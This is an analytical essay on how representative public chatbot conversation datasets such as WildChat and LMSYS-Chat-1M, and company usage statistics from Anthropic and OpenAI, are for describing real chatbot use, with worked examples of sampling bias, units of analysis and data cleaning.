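# How representative are public chatbot logs and developers' usage statistics?

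## What are these sources, and what would make one representative?

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages with text from a large language model. OpenAI opened the most popular one, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 700 million weekly users were sending it about 18 billion messages a week. Finding out what those users want from it is harder than counting them, because people may misreport their own habits in surveys and only a few companies hold the conversations themselves.

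Public knowledge therefore rests mainly on two kinds of source. Public conversation logs are datasets of full chatbot conversations that anyone may download or request. The best known are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which researchers built by putting free chatbots online and, with the users' agreement, keeping what people typed. Developer statistics are aggregate usage figures that a company computes from its own traffic and publishes without the conversations. The main ones are the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, which the company has since turned into a regular data release.

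Anyone who doubts a finding from the public logs can read the conversations and count them again under different categories. But the logs come from people who happened upon a research demo, and such people are unusual. Developer statistics describe products that people use in earnest, at work and at home, but outsiders can't read the conversations behind them. Usually no one inside the company reads them either. Instead, a classifier, here a language model instructed to assign each message or conversation to a category, labels them. Anthropic itself concedes that company analyses "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers.

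A pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026 shows why the two are hard to combine. The company let three outside research groups ask questions about Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights, its system for summarising and grouping conversations without people reading them. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check each answer against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

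### The four main sources

The table shows the latest state of each source. Anthropic last updated its Index on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the continuation of the ChatGPT study, dates from 26 October. WildChat's newest release ends in July 2025, according to *sharetrawl* (2026), a weekly-updated collection of conversations that users have shared publicly. "Consumer plans" are accounts that individuals manage, as opposed to business, enterprise, education and API accounts. The "first-party API" is programmatic access to a model, bought directly from the model's developer.

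| Source | Publisher | Product covered | Dates | Size | Released material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (newest release: WildChat-4.8M) | Ai2, a research institute | Free chatbots running OpenAI's models, on the site Hugging Face | April 2023 to July 2025 | About 4.8 million conversations | De-identified full text, with times and browser details |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Researchers at UC Berkeley and four other universities | The Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models; 25 models | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses | Full text, with model, language and moderation labels |
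| Anthropic Economic Index (June 2026 edition) | Anthropic | Claude chat; the agent products Cowork and Claude Code; first-party API | Spring 2026 | A slice of each day's conversations; the March edition used 1 million from one week | Monthly aggregates for chat with Cowork, and for the API |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT study, continued as Signals | OpenAI | ChatGPT consumer plans | Study: May 2024 to June 2025. Signals: July 2024 to September 2026 | Study: about 1.1 million conversations, one message from each | Study: aggregate shares and most classifier prompts. Signals: aggregate tables |

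The developers' tables are free to reuse. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) has a licence that requires only attribution. The tables are still of limited use to readers because they contain only the shares that the company chose to compute, without the data needed to compute others.

### Who relies on them

Labour economists want to know which parts of which jobs people already hand to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index helps them by matching conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. From those matches, Anthropic calculates each occupation's "observed exposure", the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) checks its own exposure scores against observed use, but cautions that the data reflect one platform's users and can badly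 understate what AI could do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

Anthropic writes on its *Economics* page that the data should inform decisions by workers, employers and policymakers, and OpenAI describes Signals in similar terms.

Safety researchers have relied more on the public logs, since they need the actual words. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, selected 50 conversations in which users tried to bypass a model's safeguards, replayed them to several models and checked the replies with an automatic moderation tool. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against Llama-2-13B-chat and 74% of the time against Alpaca-13B. Research on the social side of chatbots uses both kinds of source. An Oxford group in Anthropic's pilot studied how people feel while they use Claude, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026)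 looks for hostility from users in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Not all of these uses need a representative source. Fifty jailbreak attempts make a useful test if they are real and difficult, however rare they may be in ordinary traffic. But estimating how often something happens does require a representative source. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged about 5% of conversations as unsafe. That can't be assumed to be the rate for chatbots in general, because the users were testing chatbots, many of them presumably to see what they could get away with. The mistreatment study describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts come early in them.

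### Representative of whom?

Ai2 warns that WildChat has a technical tilt because the site that hosts it attracts mostly developers and others connected to the IT sector. Anthropic finds the same dataset too casual. Both can be right, since Ai2 is comparing WildChat with the broader population, while Anthropic is comparing it with Claude's traffic, which includes a lot of professional work.

A source can only be representative of a particular target population, meaning the people or conversations that a claim is about. This might be all adults who use chatbots, all work that Americans do with AI, or last month's ChatGPT messages. The sampling frame is the set of people or conversations that could have been sampled. Selection bias is a difference between the sample and the target population caused by how the sample was collected. It can occur when the frame leaves out part of the target population,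 as when a study of chatbot users covers only one company's product, or when some members of the frame are more likely than others to end up in the sample.

Chatterji and colleagues call their data "a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations". That is a fair claim for their sampling frame, logged-in consumer accounts minus several excluded groups, because they drew messages at random and reweighted them to match total message volume. With 1.1 million independent draws, the 95% margin of error on any share is at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Any larger error in describing chatbot users would come from something other than chance, so drawing ten million messages would not fix it.

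Even a perfect random sample can be wrong if its frame leaves out part of the target population. Suppose the frame covers a fraction s of that population, and some activity makes up a share a of the conversations inside the frame and a share b of those outside it. The true share is s × a + (1 − s) × b, so the sample misses it by (1 − s) × (a − b). To take invented numbers, if the frame holds 60% of all chatbot conversations, and 5% of those inside it and 35% of those outside it concern code, then the true share is 17%, but a perfect sample of the frame would give 5%.

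The formula has no term for the number of conversations sampled. The error shrinks only if the frame covers more of the target or if what it leaves out resembles what it includes. Chatterji and colleagues in effect appeal to coverage when they argue that ChatGPT's far larger pool of users brings their data closer to the average chatbot user than earlier studies of other products. That is a good argument about coverage, but it does little to show that the omitted use is similar. OpenAI notes that Signals leaves out enterprise accounts and its coding product Codex, and so "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". Anthropic's frame includes the first-party API, where Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of the Index, finds mostly business use. A filter can narrow a frame further. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), that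 the first edition kept only conversations about work, so its percentages were shares of work conversations and did not measure how much of Claude's use was work.

The definition of a target population also needs a date, because usage changes. In June 2024, 53% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work; a year later, 73% were. Even a perfect sample from June 2024 would have understated the non-work share in June 2025 by 20 points. LMSYS-Chat-1M is older still, with conversations ending in August 2023.

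*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) suggests that reweighting the public logs, so that each topic counts as much as it does in real traffic, would fix only part of the problem. If two datasets were random samples of the same population, nobody could do better than guess which one a conversation came from. Suh and Chang trained a statistical model to identify the source of English conversations from the user's messages alone, after deleting telltale markers such as name placeholders. It chose correctly between an earlier WildChat release and LMSYS-Chat-1M 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they selected subsets of the two datasets that matched in topic, in what users were trying to do, in how they followed up and in length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%.

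So at most one of the two can represent English-language chatbot use as a whole, and quite possibly neither does. We can't tell from this result how much of the difference comes from the people. The two projects offered different models over different months, and time alone seems to make some difference, because the same method distinguished conversations in the earlier WildChat release from those in the expanded one 62.8% of the time.

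### Users, conversations and messages

Even with a perfect sample from the right sampling frame, a percentage depends on the unit of analysis, which is whether the researcher counts users, conversations, messages or tokens (the word fragments a model processes and generates).

Suppose nine people each send 2 personal messages a week, and a tenth person sends 82 messages about code. Coders are then 10% of users, while coding accounts for 82 of the 100 messages, or 82%. Both figures are exact and unbiased, but they would give readers very different impressions of how people use chatbots.

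Counting conversations instead gives a different share. If each personal message is its own conversation and the coder's 82 messages fall into 4 long sessions, coding is 4 of 22 conversations, or 18%. For a subset of about 130,000 users, Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in which people count in proportion to how much they write, and another with at most six messages from each person. Applying the six-message cap to the ten imaginary people leaves 24 messages, 6 of them about code, so the coding share drops from 82% to 25%. It stays above 10% because the light users never reach the cap.

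The gap between the message figure and the user figure equals the covariance between how many messages people send and whether they code (a measure of how closely the two are related), divided by the average number of messages per person. Here that is 7.2 divided by 10, or 72 percentage points. The gap would disappear if heavy and light users did the same things, but that is unlikely with chatbots.

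Chatterji and colleagues report that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, but they do not necessarily make up nearly half of adult users. The study also counts each account as a user, though one person may have several. Anthropic (2026) explains in the March edition of the Index that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier then labels as distinct tasks, so a single job can be counted many times.

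The contrast is starker in the June edition, where Anthropic (2026) compares a survey of Claude users with their traffic. People in management occupations make up 23% of the respondents, while management tasks account for 4% of sessions. Part of this gap may come from who answers surveys, but Anthropic attributes it to managers using Claude for things other than managing. The 23% is a share of people, classified by job, and the 4% is a share of sessions, classified by content, so reading the 4% as the share of managers among Claude's users would be badly wrong.

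The right unit depends on the question. Counting messages or tokens makes sense for measuring how much coding work passes through chatbots, but finding out how many people have changed how they work requires counting people. The choice matters a lot when studying the social effects of chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues put 1.9% of ChatGPT messages under relationships and personal reflection. That could mean that one user in fifty talks to ChatGPT about nothing else, or that every user brings up such matters in about one message in fifty. A psychologist would have very different concerns in each case, but we can't tell from the share of messages which is true.

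## Who wrote the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M?

Neither dataset records a writer's age, occupation or reason for visiting. WildChat includes a rough location and some browser details, while LMSYS-Chat-1M includes only the text and a few automatic labels. Researchers have had to infer who the writers were from what each project offered visitors and from the conversations themselves.

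### How the two projects collected conversations

In April 2023 Ai2 put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, where developers host small applications. One ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to consent twice to the collection of their data. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, quote the second request: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

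By the end of April 2024, Ai2 had collected the roughly one million conversations in its first release, WildChat-1M. About half are in English. The service stayed open and changed models over time. In the newest release, WildChat-4.8M, 90% of the conversations are with two later models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

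Gupta and colleagues suggest that some visitors chose such a site over ChatGPT because they had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, and that others wanted to push the models towards explicit or prohibited content. Ai2 thinks that anonymity may have drawn out conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration. But visitors also knew that strangers might read what they wrote, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) warns that this may have changed their behaviour. Presumably it made some of them more guarded. We can't tell how strong any of these effects was without seeing what the same people wrote elsewhere.

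LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a site where visitors could talk to a single model, compare two models of their choice side by side, or enter a "battle" between two anonymous models picked at random. Visitors agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The site's team regularly published a leaderboard of the models to keep people interested. Zheng and colleagues believe that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

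Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) write in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people used LMSYS to evaluate models, whereas WildChat reflects users' real needs more closely. Some of their evidence comes from replies that users praised. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreak attempts, and the praise served to coax the model further. In WildChat, the praised replies tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

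The contrast is probably right, but Liu and colleagues overstate it by treating all of LMSYS-Chat-1M as comparisons between anonymous models. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, accounts for 49% of the conversations because it was the site's default. It could hardly have reached that share if most visitors had been judging randomly drawn pairs, so many must have just chatted with the default model.

Few of these users were talking to the best models of the time. GPT-4 accounts for 0.7% of the conversations and Claude 2 for 0.2%. People may stop asking a model to debug programs once they find it can't, so the tasks they choose could depend on which model a project offered.

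LMSYS-Chat-1M also has a larger share of English than WildChat. An automatic detector found 154 languages, but *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* counts 777,453 of the million conversations tagged as English. Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish are the next most common.

### Why internet addresses are a poor count of people

Zheng and colleagues list 210,479 users for LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they counted IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. WildChat publishes a hash of each address, a code that is always the same for a given address but doesn't reveal it. Neither site had accounts, so researchers have little other evidence of how many people wrote the conversations.

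Counting IP addresses can overstate or understate the number of users. Someone who uses a chatbot at home, in a café and at the library appears as three users, while colleagues who share an office network may appear as one. In their study of fiction in WildChat-1M, Gupta and colleagues tried to correct the overcount by merging addresses from the same state that had sent very similar prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 people. The method can't separate people who share an address, and it may wrongly merge strangers who copied the same popular prompt.

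Despite this uncertainty, a small number of people clearly wrote a large part of WildChat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts over 2.6 million users and nearly 4.7 million conversations in WildChat-4.8M. Nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation, which accounts for about 2.5 million conversations. The remaining 130,000 or so users must have written the other 2.2 million, an average of about 17 each. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity.

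Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M contain a request for fiction, which they define broadly to include role-play and erotica. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. One user wrote over 30 versions of a story about a news editor who travels back in time to stop her parents' forced marriage. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction dropped to 7.1%.

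The share of users who ever ask for fiction must be higher than the lower figure, since the sample may contain some other conversation from a user who asks for it only occasionally. But the lower figure does show that the one-third share of fiction in WildChat reflects the habits of a few hundred very persistent people far more than those of the typical user.

### What the publishers removed

Both teams tried to protect the privacy of the people in the conversations, but in different ways. Ai2 used automatic tools to remove names, email addresses and similar details from WildChat. Other researchers later found sensitive information that these tools had missed, and Ai2 scrubbed the data again.

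Zheng and colleagues write that they tried to remove whole conversations containing personal details from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The release also contains many redactions within conversations. In samples of English conversations, Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28.2% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but redaction placeholders in only 0.8% of those from WildChat-1M and 1.3% of those from WildChat-4.8M. Visitors to one site are unlikely to have mentioned people over twenty times as often, so the gap probably reflects the redaction tools. Placeholders show where text was removed, but nothing in the release marks the conversations that the LMSYS team deleted outright, so outsiders can't tell how many of those were requests for help with, say, a reference letter or a family dispute.

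The datasets differ even more in how they treat offensive content. The LMSYS team kept unsafe conversations for safety research, while Ai2 removed them from the standard version of WildChat-4.8M. Ai2 took out 1.54 million conversations as toxic, almost a third of the full collection of about 4.74 million (rounded up in the name), leaving 3,199,860. In WildChat-1M, a conversation counts as toxic if either of two automatic tools flags even one message in it.

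Removing toxic conversations also changes the mix of topics. Based on the counts that Gupta and colleagues publish for WildChat-1M, the tools flagged 35% of its English fiction conversations but only 7% of the others. Dropping every flagged conversation would therefore lower the share of fiction from 34% to 27%.

The share of explicit material falls even further. Gupta and colleagues' classifier labelled 10% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M as sexually explicit. Researchers who classified the standard version of WildChat-4.8M put only about half a percent of conversations in their "adult" category. That category is narrower, because erotic stories could also fall under creative writing, but Ai2's filter probably accounts for most of the drop. The 3.2 million conversations in the standard version are therefore not a reliable measure of how often people use chatbots for sexual content.

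### Automated traffic in WildChat-4.8M

Programs may have sent some of the prompts in these datasets. Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts of 100,000 randomly chosen English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 groups by similarity. Most of the prompts concerned coding and software, but two groups contained many copies of the same template, which someone may have submitted with a script. The team kept these prompts, arguing that filtering them out would make the data less faithful to what the site received.

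WildChat-4.8M has the same problem on a much larger scale. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt != Adapt*, call a conversation templated if it is one of at least 100 that begin with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the 3.2 million conversations.

In the most common template, which appears in 200,698 conversations, the user tells the model that it is an AI named Zexy chatting in a group for the online game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof (2026, *A paradox of AI fluency*) think someone was using Ai2's free service to run their own chatbot. Other templates are for translating recipes into French, deciding whether a text is a job advertisement, or labeling the names and concepts in financial documents. These look like requests that a program sends thousands of times with a different text attached, which would mean that someone was using a free chatbot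 in place of the paid API. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their API traffic apart from their chat products, but WildChat records both kinds of use in a single log.

Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, in intense bursts. The number of different addresses jumped at the same time, and the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. Either a single operator sending requests through many addresses or a sudden crowd of new visitors would produce this pattern. If operators were responsible, many of the roughly 2.5 million "users" with one conversation each aren't separate people.

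Templated conversations can also come from real people. The second most common template, with 145,547 conversations, asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It went viral in 2023, and most people who pasted it in were presumably curious what it would do.

Potts and Sudhof found that such traffic can badly distort a trend. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 and had a language model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. The Blockman and Midjourney templates made up 22% of the sample. All the Blockman conversations fell between April and July 2025, when they made up about 41% of the sampled conversations. The share of users with minimal skill rose steeply that spring with the Blockman conversations included, but only modestly without them. The main cause of the steep rise was one bot in a gaming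 group, but anyone who missed the template could have concluded that people were suddenly getting much worse at using AI.

Researchers now clean WildChat before using it, but their different rules produce very different datasets. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* started from the standard version and removed duplicates, non-English conversations and those already in WildChat-1M, which left 1,016,665. It then removed conversations with frequently repeated seven-word openings, which cut the total by 76%, to 247,830. Hicke and Tomlinson define templates much more strictly, and they suspect that their rule misses some automated use. The seven-word rule probably removes too much, since many people begin ordinary requests in the same way. The true share of automated traffic may well lie between the two figures, but nobody has established it.

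Filters for templates leave other oddities in place. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes visitors who got around the site's restrictions by pasting an earlier chat, or a series of worked examples, into their first message. A pasted chat appears in the log as a single user message, even though a model wrote part of it. The same study removed every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from the video game Doki Doki Literature Club, because one user had written so many stories about them.

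Whether to drop all this traffic depends on the population being studied. Potts and Sudhof leave both large templates out of their main analysis, but point out that a company running a chatbot would have to deal with this kind of traffic too. But a claim about what people do with chatbots should not count one bot's 200,000 messages as separate choices by people.

### How WildChat compares with Bing Copilot

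Hicke and Tomlinson provide the most direct evidence on how unusual WildChat's users are. They compared WildChat's users with those of Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. Tomlinson could study Copilot's logs as a researcher at Microsoft.

The Copilot data covers conversations in the English-language interface from January to September 2024. To follow people from their first conversation, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months. They then sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on 50 days or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations, with many more heavy users than a simple random sample would contain. They call users with 1 to 10 active days low-activity and those with 26 or more high-activity.

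For WildChat they had to treat each hashed address as a user. They discarded addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations, since these were probably shared networks. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. They used only conversations before September 2024 to avoid most of the automated traffic. GPT-4o-mini then assigned each conversation in both datasets to one of nine intents, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and one of thirty domains, such as programming or travel.

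They measured the difference between the two datasets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares. Let pᵢ be the share of category i in one dataset, qᵢ its share in the other, and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where the sums run over all categories. If both datasets have the same shares, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and so is the divergence. It is largest when the datasets have no category in common, reaching 1 with logarithms to base 2 and about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

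Hicke and Tomlinson report that WildChat is closer to Copilot's high-activity users than to its low-activity ones. For intent, the distance is 0.26 to high-activity users and 0.34 to low-activity users. For domain, it is 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. They conclude that WildChat over-represents "power users".

The reported values seem to be Jensen–Shannon distances, which are square roots of the divergence. For low-activity users in both datasets, the published domain shares give a divergence of about 0.085 with natural logarithms. Its square root is 0.29, close to the reported 0.28. Taking the square root doesn't change which group WildChat resembles more, but reading 0.28 as the divergence would overstate it more than threefold. Creative writing contributes over two fifths of the 0.085, and programming about a seventh.

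The domain shares used to calculate these values are more informative than the summary number. Here are six of the thirty domains, as percentages of each group's conversations.

| Domain | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and scripting | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
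| Professional writing and editing | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Differences in user activity alone cannot explain why programming makes up a larger share of conversations in WildChat than in Copilot. The programming shares in Copilot's activity groups are 5.1%, 7.7% and 8.9%, so no mix of those groups could have an overall share above 8.9%. In WildChat, the share is 14.5% even among low-activity users.

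The crude way of identifying users can't explain the difference either. A heavy user whose IP address keeps changing would look like several light ones, which could make WildChat's low-activity group resemble heavy users. But even if those people behaved like heavy Copilot users, only about 9% of their conversations would be about programming.

WildChat's users are better described as people with an unusual interest in code and stories, whether or not they came often, than as power users. In some domains they don't resemble power users. Heavy Copilot users ask more about health than light ones do, but WildChat users ask about it less than either group. WildChat's low-activity users do no more professional writing than Copilot's low-activity users.

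Part of the gap may also come from Copilot, which is built into a search engine and so receives many search queries, lowering the percentage of everything else. In the first ten days of the study period, 62.4% of its users' tasks were simple factual lookups and another 5.3% were attempts to reach a website, as when someone types "facebook" into a search box. In WildChat, lookups began at 32.2%, and people almost never used the chatbot to reach a website. The comparison shows convincingly that WildChat's users differ from Copilot's. It gives weaker support to Hicke and Tomlinson's broader claim that WildChat doesn't represent typical use, because nobody has shown that Copilot does.

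Excluding people who were already using Copilot in early 2024 could widen the gap further, because it probably removed some of Copilot's keenest early adopters while WildChat's stayed in. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that differences in processing may explain some of their findings. The Copilot data comes only from 2024 and from an English-language interface, and the WildChat conversations in the comparison date from before September 2024, so the result may not hold for other languages or for the chatbots people use now. Hicke and Tomlinson released their code and their labels for WildChat, but nobody outside Microsoft can check the Copilot half of the comparison.

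Another of their results suggests that the differences would persist if WildChat ran for longer. Individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over time. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. If people mostly keep the habits they arrive with, a site that attracts programmers and fiction writers will continue to collect code and fiction.

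### Would reweighting by topic help?

One could correct for this by counting over-represented topics less. If programming makes up 14.5% of WildChat but 5% of the target population's conversations, each programming conversation would count as about a third of a conversation and every other one as slightly more than one. Survey researchers routinely do this with age and sex. But it only works if WildChat's programming conversations resemble those people have elsewhere.

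Suh and Chang, whose statistical model could usually tell an earlier WildChat release from LMSYS-Chat-1M, tested this idea on more datasets. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven: two WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2025 set from Chatbot Arena, two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly, and one that Anthropic had gathered from paid workers. After they removed duplicates and boilerplate prompts, the model identified the correct source from the users' words 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

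Their matching test, in which both datasets had the same mix of topics, aims, follow-ups and lengths, gave much the same result for two other pairs of datasets. Both pairs include ShareGPT, one of the collections of publicly shared conversations.

| Pair | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat-1M and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
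| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Matching lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, or 8% to 18% of the model's advantage over guessing, so reweighting by topic would leave most of the difference. People in two datasets ask in different ways even when they want the same kind of thing on the same subject.

A user's first message contains most of the information that helps the model identify a dataset. In a test with three datasets, the model identified the correct one 72.5% of the time from all of a user's messages and 68.8% from only the first. Using only the number of messages, it was correct 36.4% of the time, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Converting the text to lower case made almost no difference. Besides differences in people and models, a few prolific writers could contribute to the model's accuracy. Characters who recur in hundreds of their stories would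 help it recognise a dataset but wouldn't be evidence about the other users.

As Suh and Chang point out, none of this shows which dataset is representative, since the model only measures how much datasets differ from one another. WildChat-4.8M was the hardest of the seven to recognise, with only 25.7% of its conversations correctly identified, but the model mostly mistook it for WildChat-1M, which came from the same service. The low score is therefore not evidence that WildChat-4.8M is typical of chatbot use.

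The model might, however, allow a better correction than topics do. When Suh and Chang matched datasets on the model's scores, without using any categories, the differences in categories also shrank. Between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the difference in what users were trying to do fell from 13.05 percentage points to 1.57, close to the 1.27 expected by chance. In principle, researchers could reweight WildChat in this way until it resembled everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude. But they would first need to train the model on a representative sample of those conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release one.

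## Whose messages does OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use count?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., September 2025) uses a random sample of OpenAI's own records, so a few prolific storytellers could not dominate the results as they do in WildChat. But the sample leaves out several groups of people whose messages could have changed the percentages.

### The samples and their sizes

The study combines a full count of messages with samples of messages that a classifier labelled.

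| Dataset | Contents | Dates | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth data | Daily message counts for all users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans | November 2022 to September 2025 | Total volume and growth |
| Main sample | About 1.1 million conversations, one message from each | 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 | Shares of topics and of work |
| Subset, by volume | 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users | 15 May 2024 to 31 July 2025 | Differences between groups of users |
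| Subset, capped | Up to six messages from each of those users | 15 May 2024 to 31 July 2025 | Differences between groups of users |

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the study's size as 1.5 million conversations, but the main results are based on 1.1 million. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The closest figure in the paper is the 1.58 million messages from the subset of users, so OpenAI probably rounded that number down and called the messages conversations. If so, the 1.5 million figure describes the data used to compare occupations, not the data used for the headline shares of topics and work.

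Those 1.58 million messages also contain less information than the same number of independent messages would, because they average about 12 per user and one person's messages tend to resemble each other. If n messages come from people who each contribute m of them, and ρ measures how alike two messages from the same person are (0 for no more alike than strangers' messages, 1 for identical), they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent messages. If ρ were 0.2, a value made up for illustration, the 1.58 million would be equivalent to about 490,000 independent messages, which is still plenty for broad comparisons.

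The design of the main sample matters more. It takes only one message from each conversation, so a conversation with forty messages counts no more than a conversation with one. Suppose one person asks a single question about the weather and another spends nine messages fixing a spreadsheet for work. Work accounts for 90% of the messages but would make up only half of the sample.

If conversation c has m_c messages and a fraction f_c of them concern work, the method estimates the plain average of f_c over all conversations. The share of all messages that concern work is Σ m_c f_c / Σ m_c, which gives longer conversations more weight. The two figures agree only if work conversations are about as long as others. Chatterji and colleagues reweight the sample, but only so that each day counts according to its total volume. Their "shares of messages" are therefore closer to shares of conversations.

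### What the study leaves out

Chatterji and colleagues list their exclusions clearly, but they don't test how any of them changes the results.

Leaving out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans almost certainly lowers the measured share of work messages, and it may also distort the trend. For example, an employee might have used her own account for work in 2024 until her company bought an Enterprise plan. Her work messages would then drop out of the data, while those about recipes and travel plans would stay. Her use would appear to become more personal, even though she used ChatGPT for work as much as before.

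Users can tell OpenAI not to train its models on their messages, and the study excludes everyone who did so. A lawyer with confidential contracts has a good reason to opt out, but so does someone with an embarrassing medical question. The exclusion could lower the measured share of messages about work or about sensitive personal topics, and it's hard to guess which effect is larger. Chatterji and colleagues don't report how many people opted out. Their growth data includes everyone's message counts, plan and country, so they could have given some indication of how these users differ from the rest without classifying any of their messages.

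The study also excludes users who gave their age as under 18. Teenagers presumably use ChatGPT mostly for school and leisure, so excluding them raises the share of messages about paid work and lowers the share about tutoring. Some minors remain in the sample because they gave a false age or none.

Deleted conversations are probably more personal than average. Excluding them could also make private use seem to have grown faster than it did. If Chatterji and colleagues removed deleted conversations only when they assembled the data, users had a year longer to delete a conversation from June 2024 than one from June 2025, so the older months would have lost more of their personal conversations.

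The study also excludes accounts that OpenAI banned or that were deactivated. It therefore can't measure how often people use ChatGPT for purposes such as fraud, and it misses some people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. The exclusion may make the broad usage shares more accurate, since bans can remove automated traffic of the kind that flooded WildChat.

Chatterji and colleagues also excluded messages from logged-out users, to keep the series consistent. People have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024, but the researchers had these messages only from March 2025 onwards. Someone who doesn't log in probably has a quick question, so the study likely understates simple lookups and non-work use. The researchers could have checked this for the last months of the sample, when they had both kinds of message, but they say only that logged-out users were a minority. The count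 of 700 million weekly users includes logged-out users, so it covers a wider group than the percentages do.

Some of these exclusions lower the share of messages about work and others raise it. They may partly cancel out, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much, because the study doesn't report how many messages each one removed.

### How the study inferred gender, age and occupation

OpenAI doesn't ask its users for their gender, so Chatterji and colleagues looked up the first names of a random sample of over 1.1 million users worldwide in public lists, including the World Gender Name Dictionary and American, Brazilian and Latin American lists of popular names. They labelled a name "unknown" if it was missing from the lists, if a list marked it as ambiguous, or if the lists disagreed substantially.

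Among users whose names Chatterji and colleagues could classify, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's release. By July 2025, according to OpenAI, 52% had typically feminine names, up from 37% in January 2024. Chatterji and colleagues don't say with these results what share of names they could classify. If 30% were unknown, for example, the true share of women could be anywhere from 36% to 66%, even if every classified name were right. The extremes are very unlikely. But the name lists probably cover some countries better than others, and ChatGPT was growing fastest in poorer countries, so part of the change could come from which names the lists contain. That probably doesn't explain all of the fall in the masculine share from 80% to 48%, which is very large, but the claim that women had slightly overtaken men is much less secure.

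The study takes users' ages from what they entered when they registered. Only some users gave an age, and again Chatterji and colleagues don't report how many. The finding that people under 26 send nearly half (46%) of adults' messages applies only to users who gave an age. In a blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist asks whether younger people are more likely to disclose their age. If they were twice as likely as older users, their true share would be about 30%. Minors who claim to be adults would inflate the youngest group's share further.

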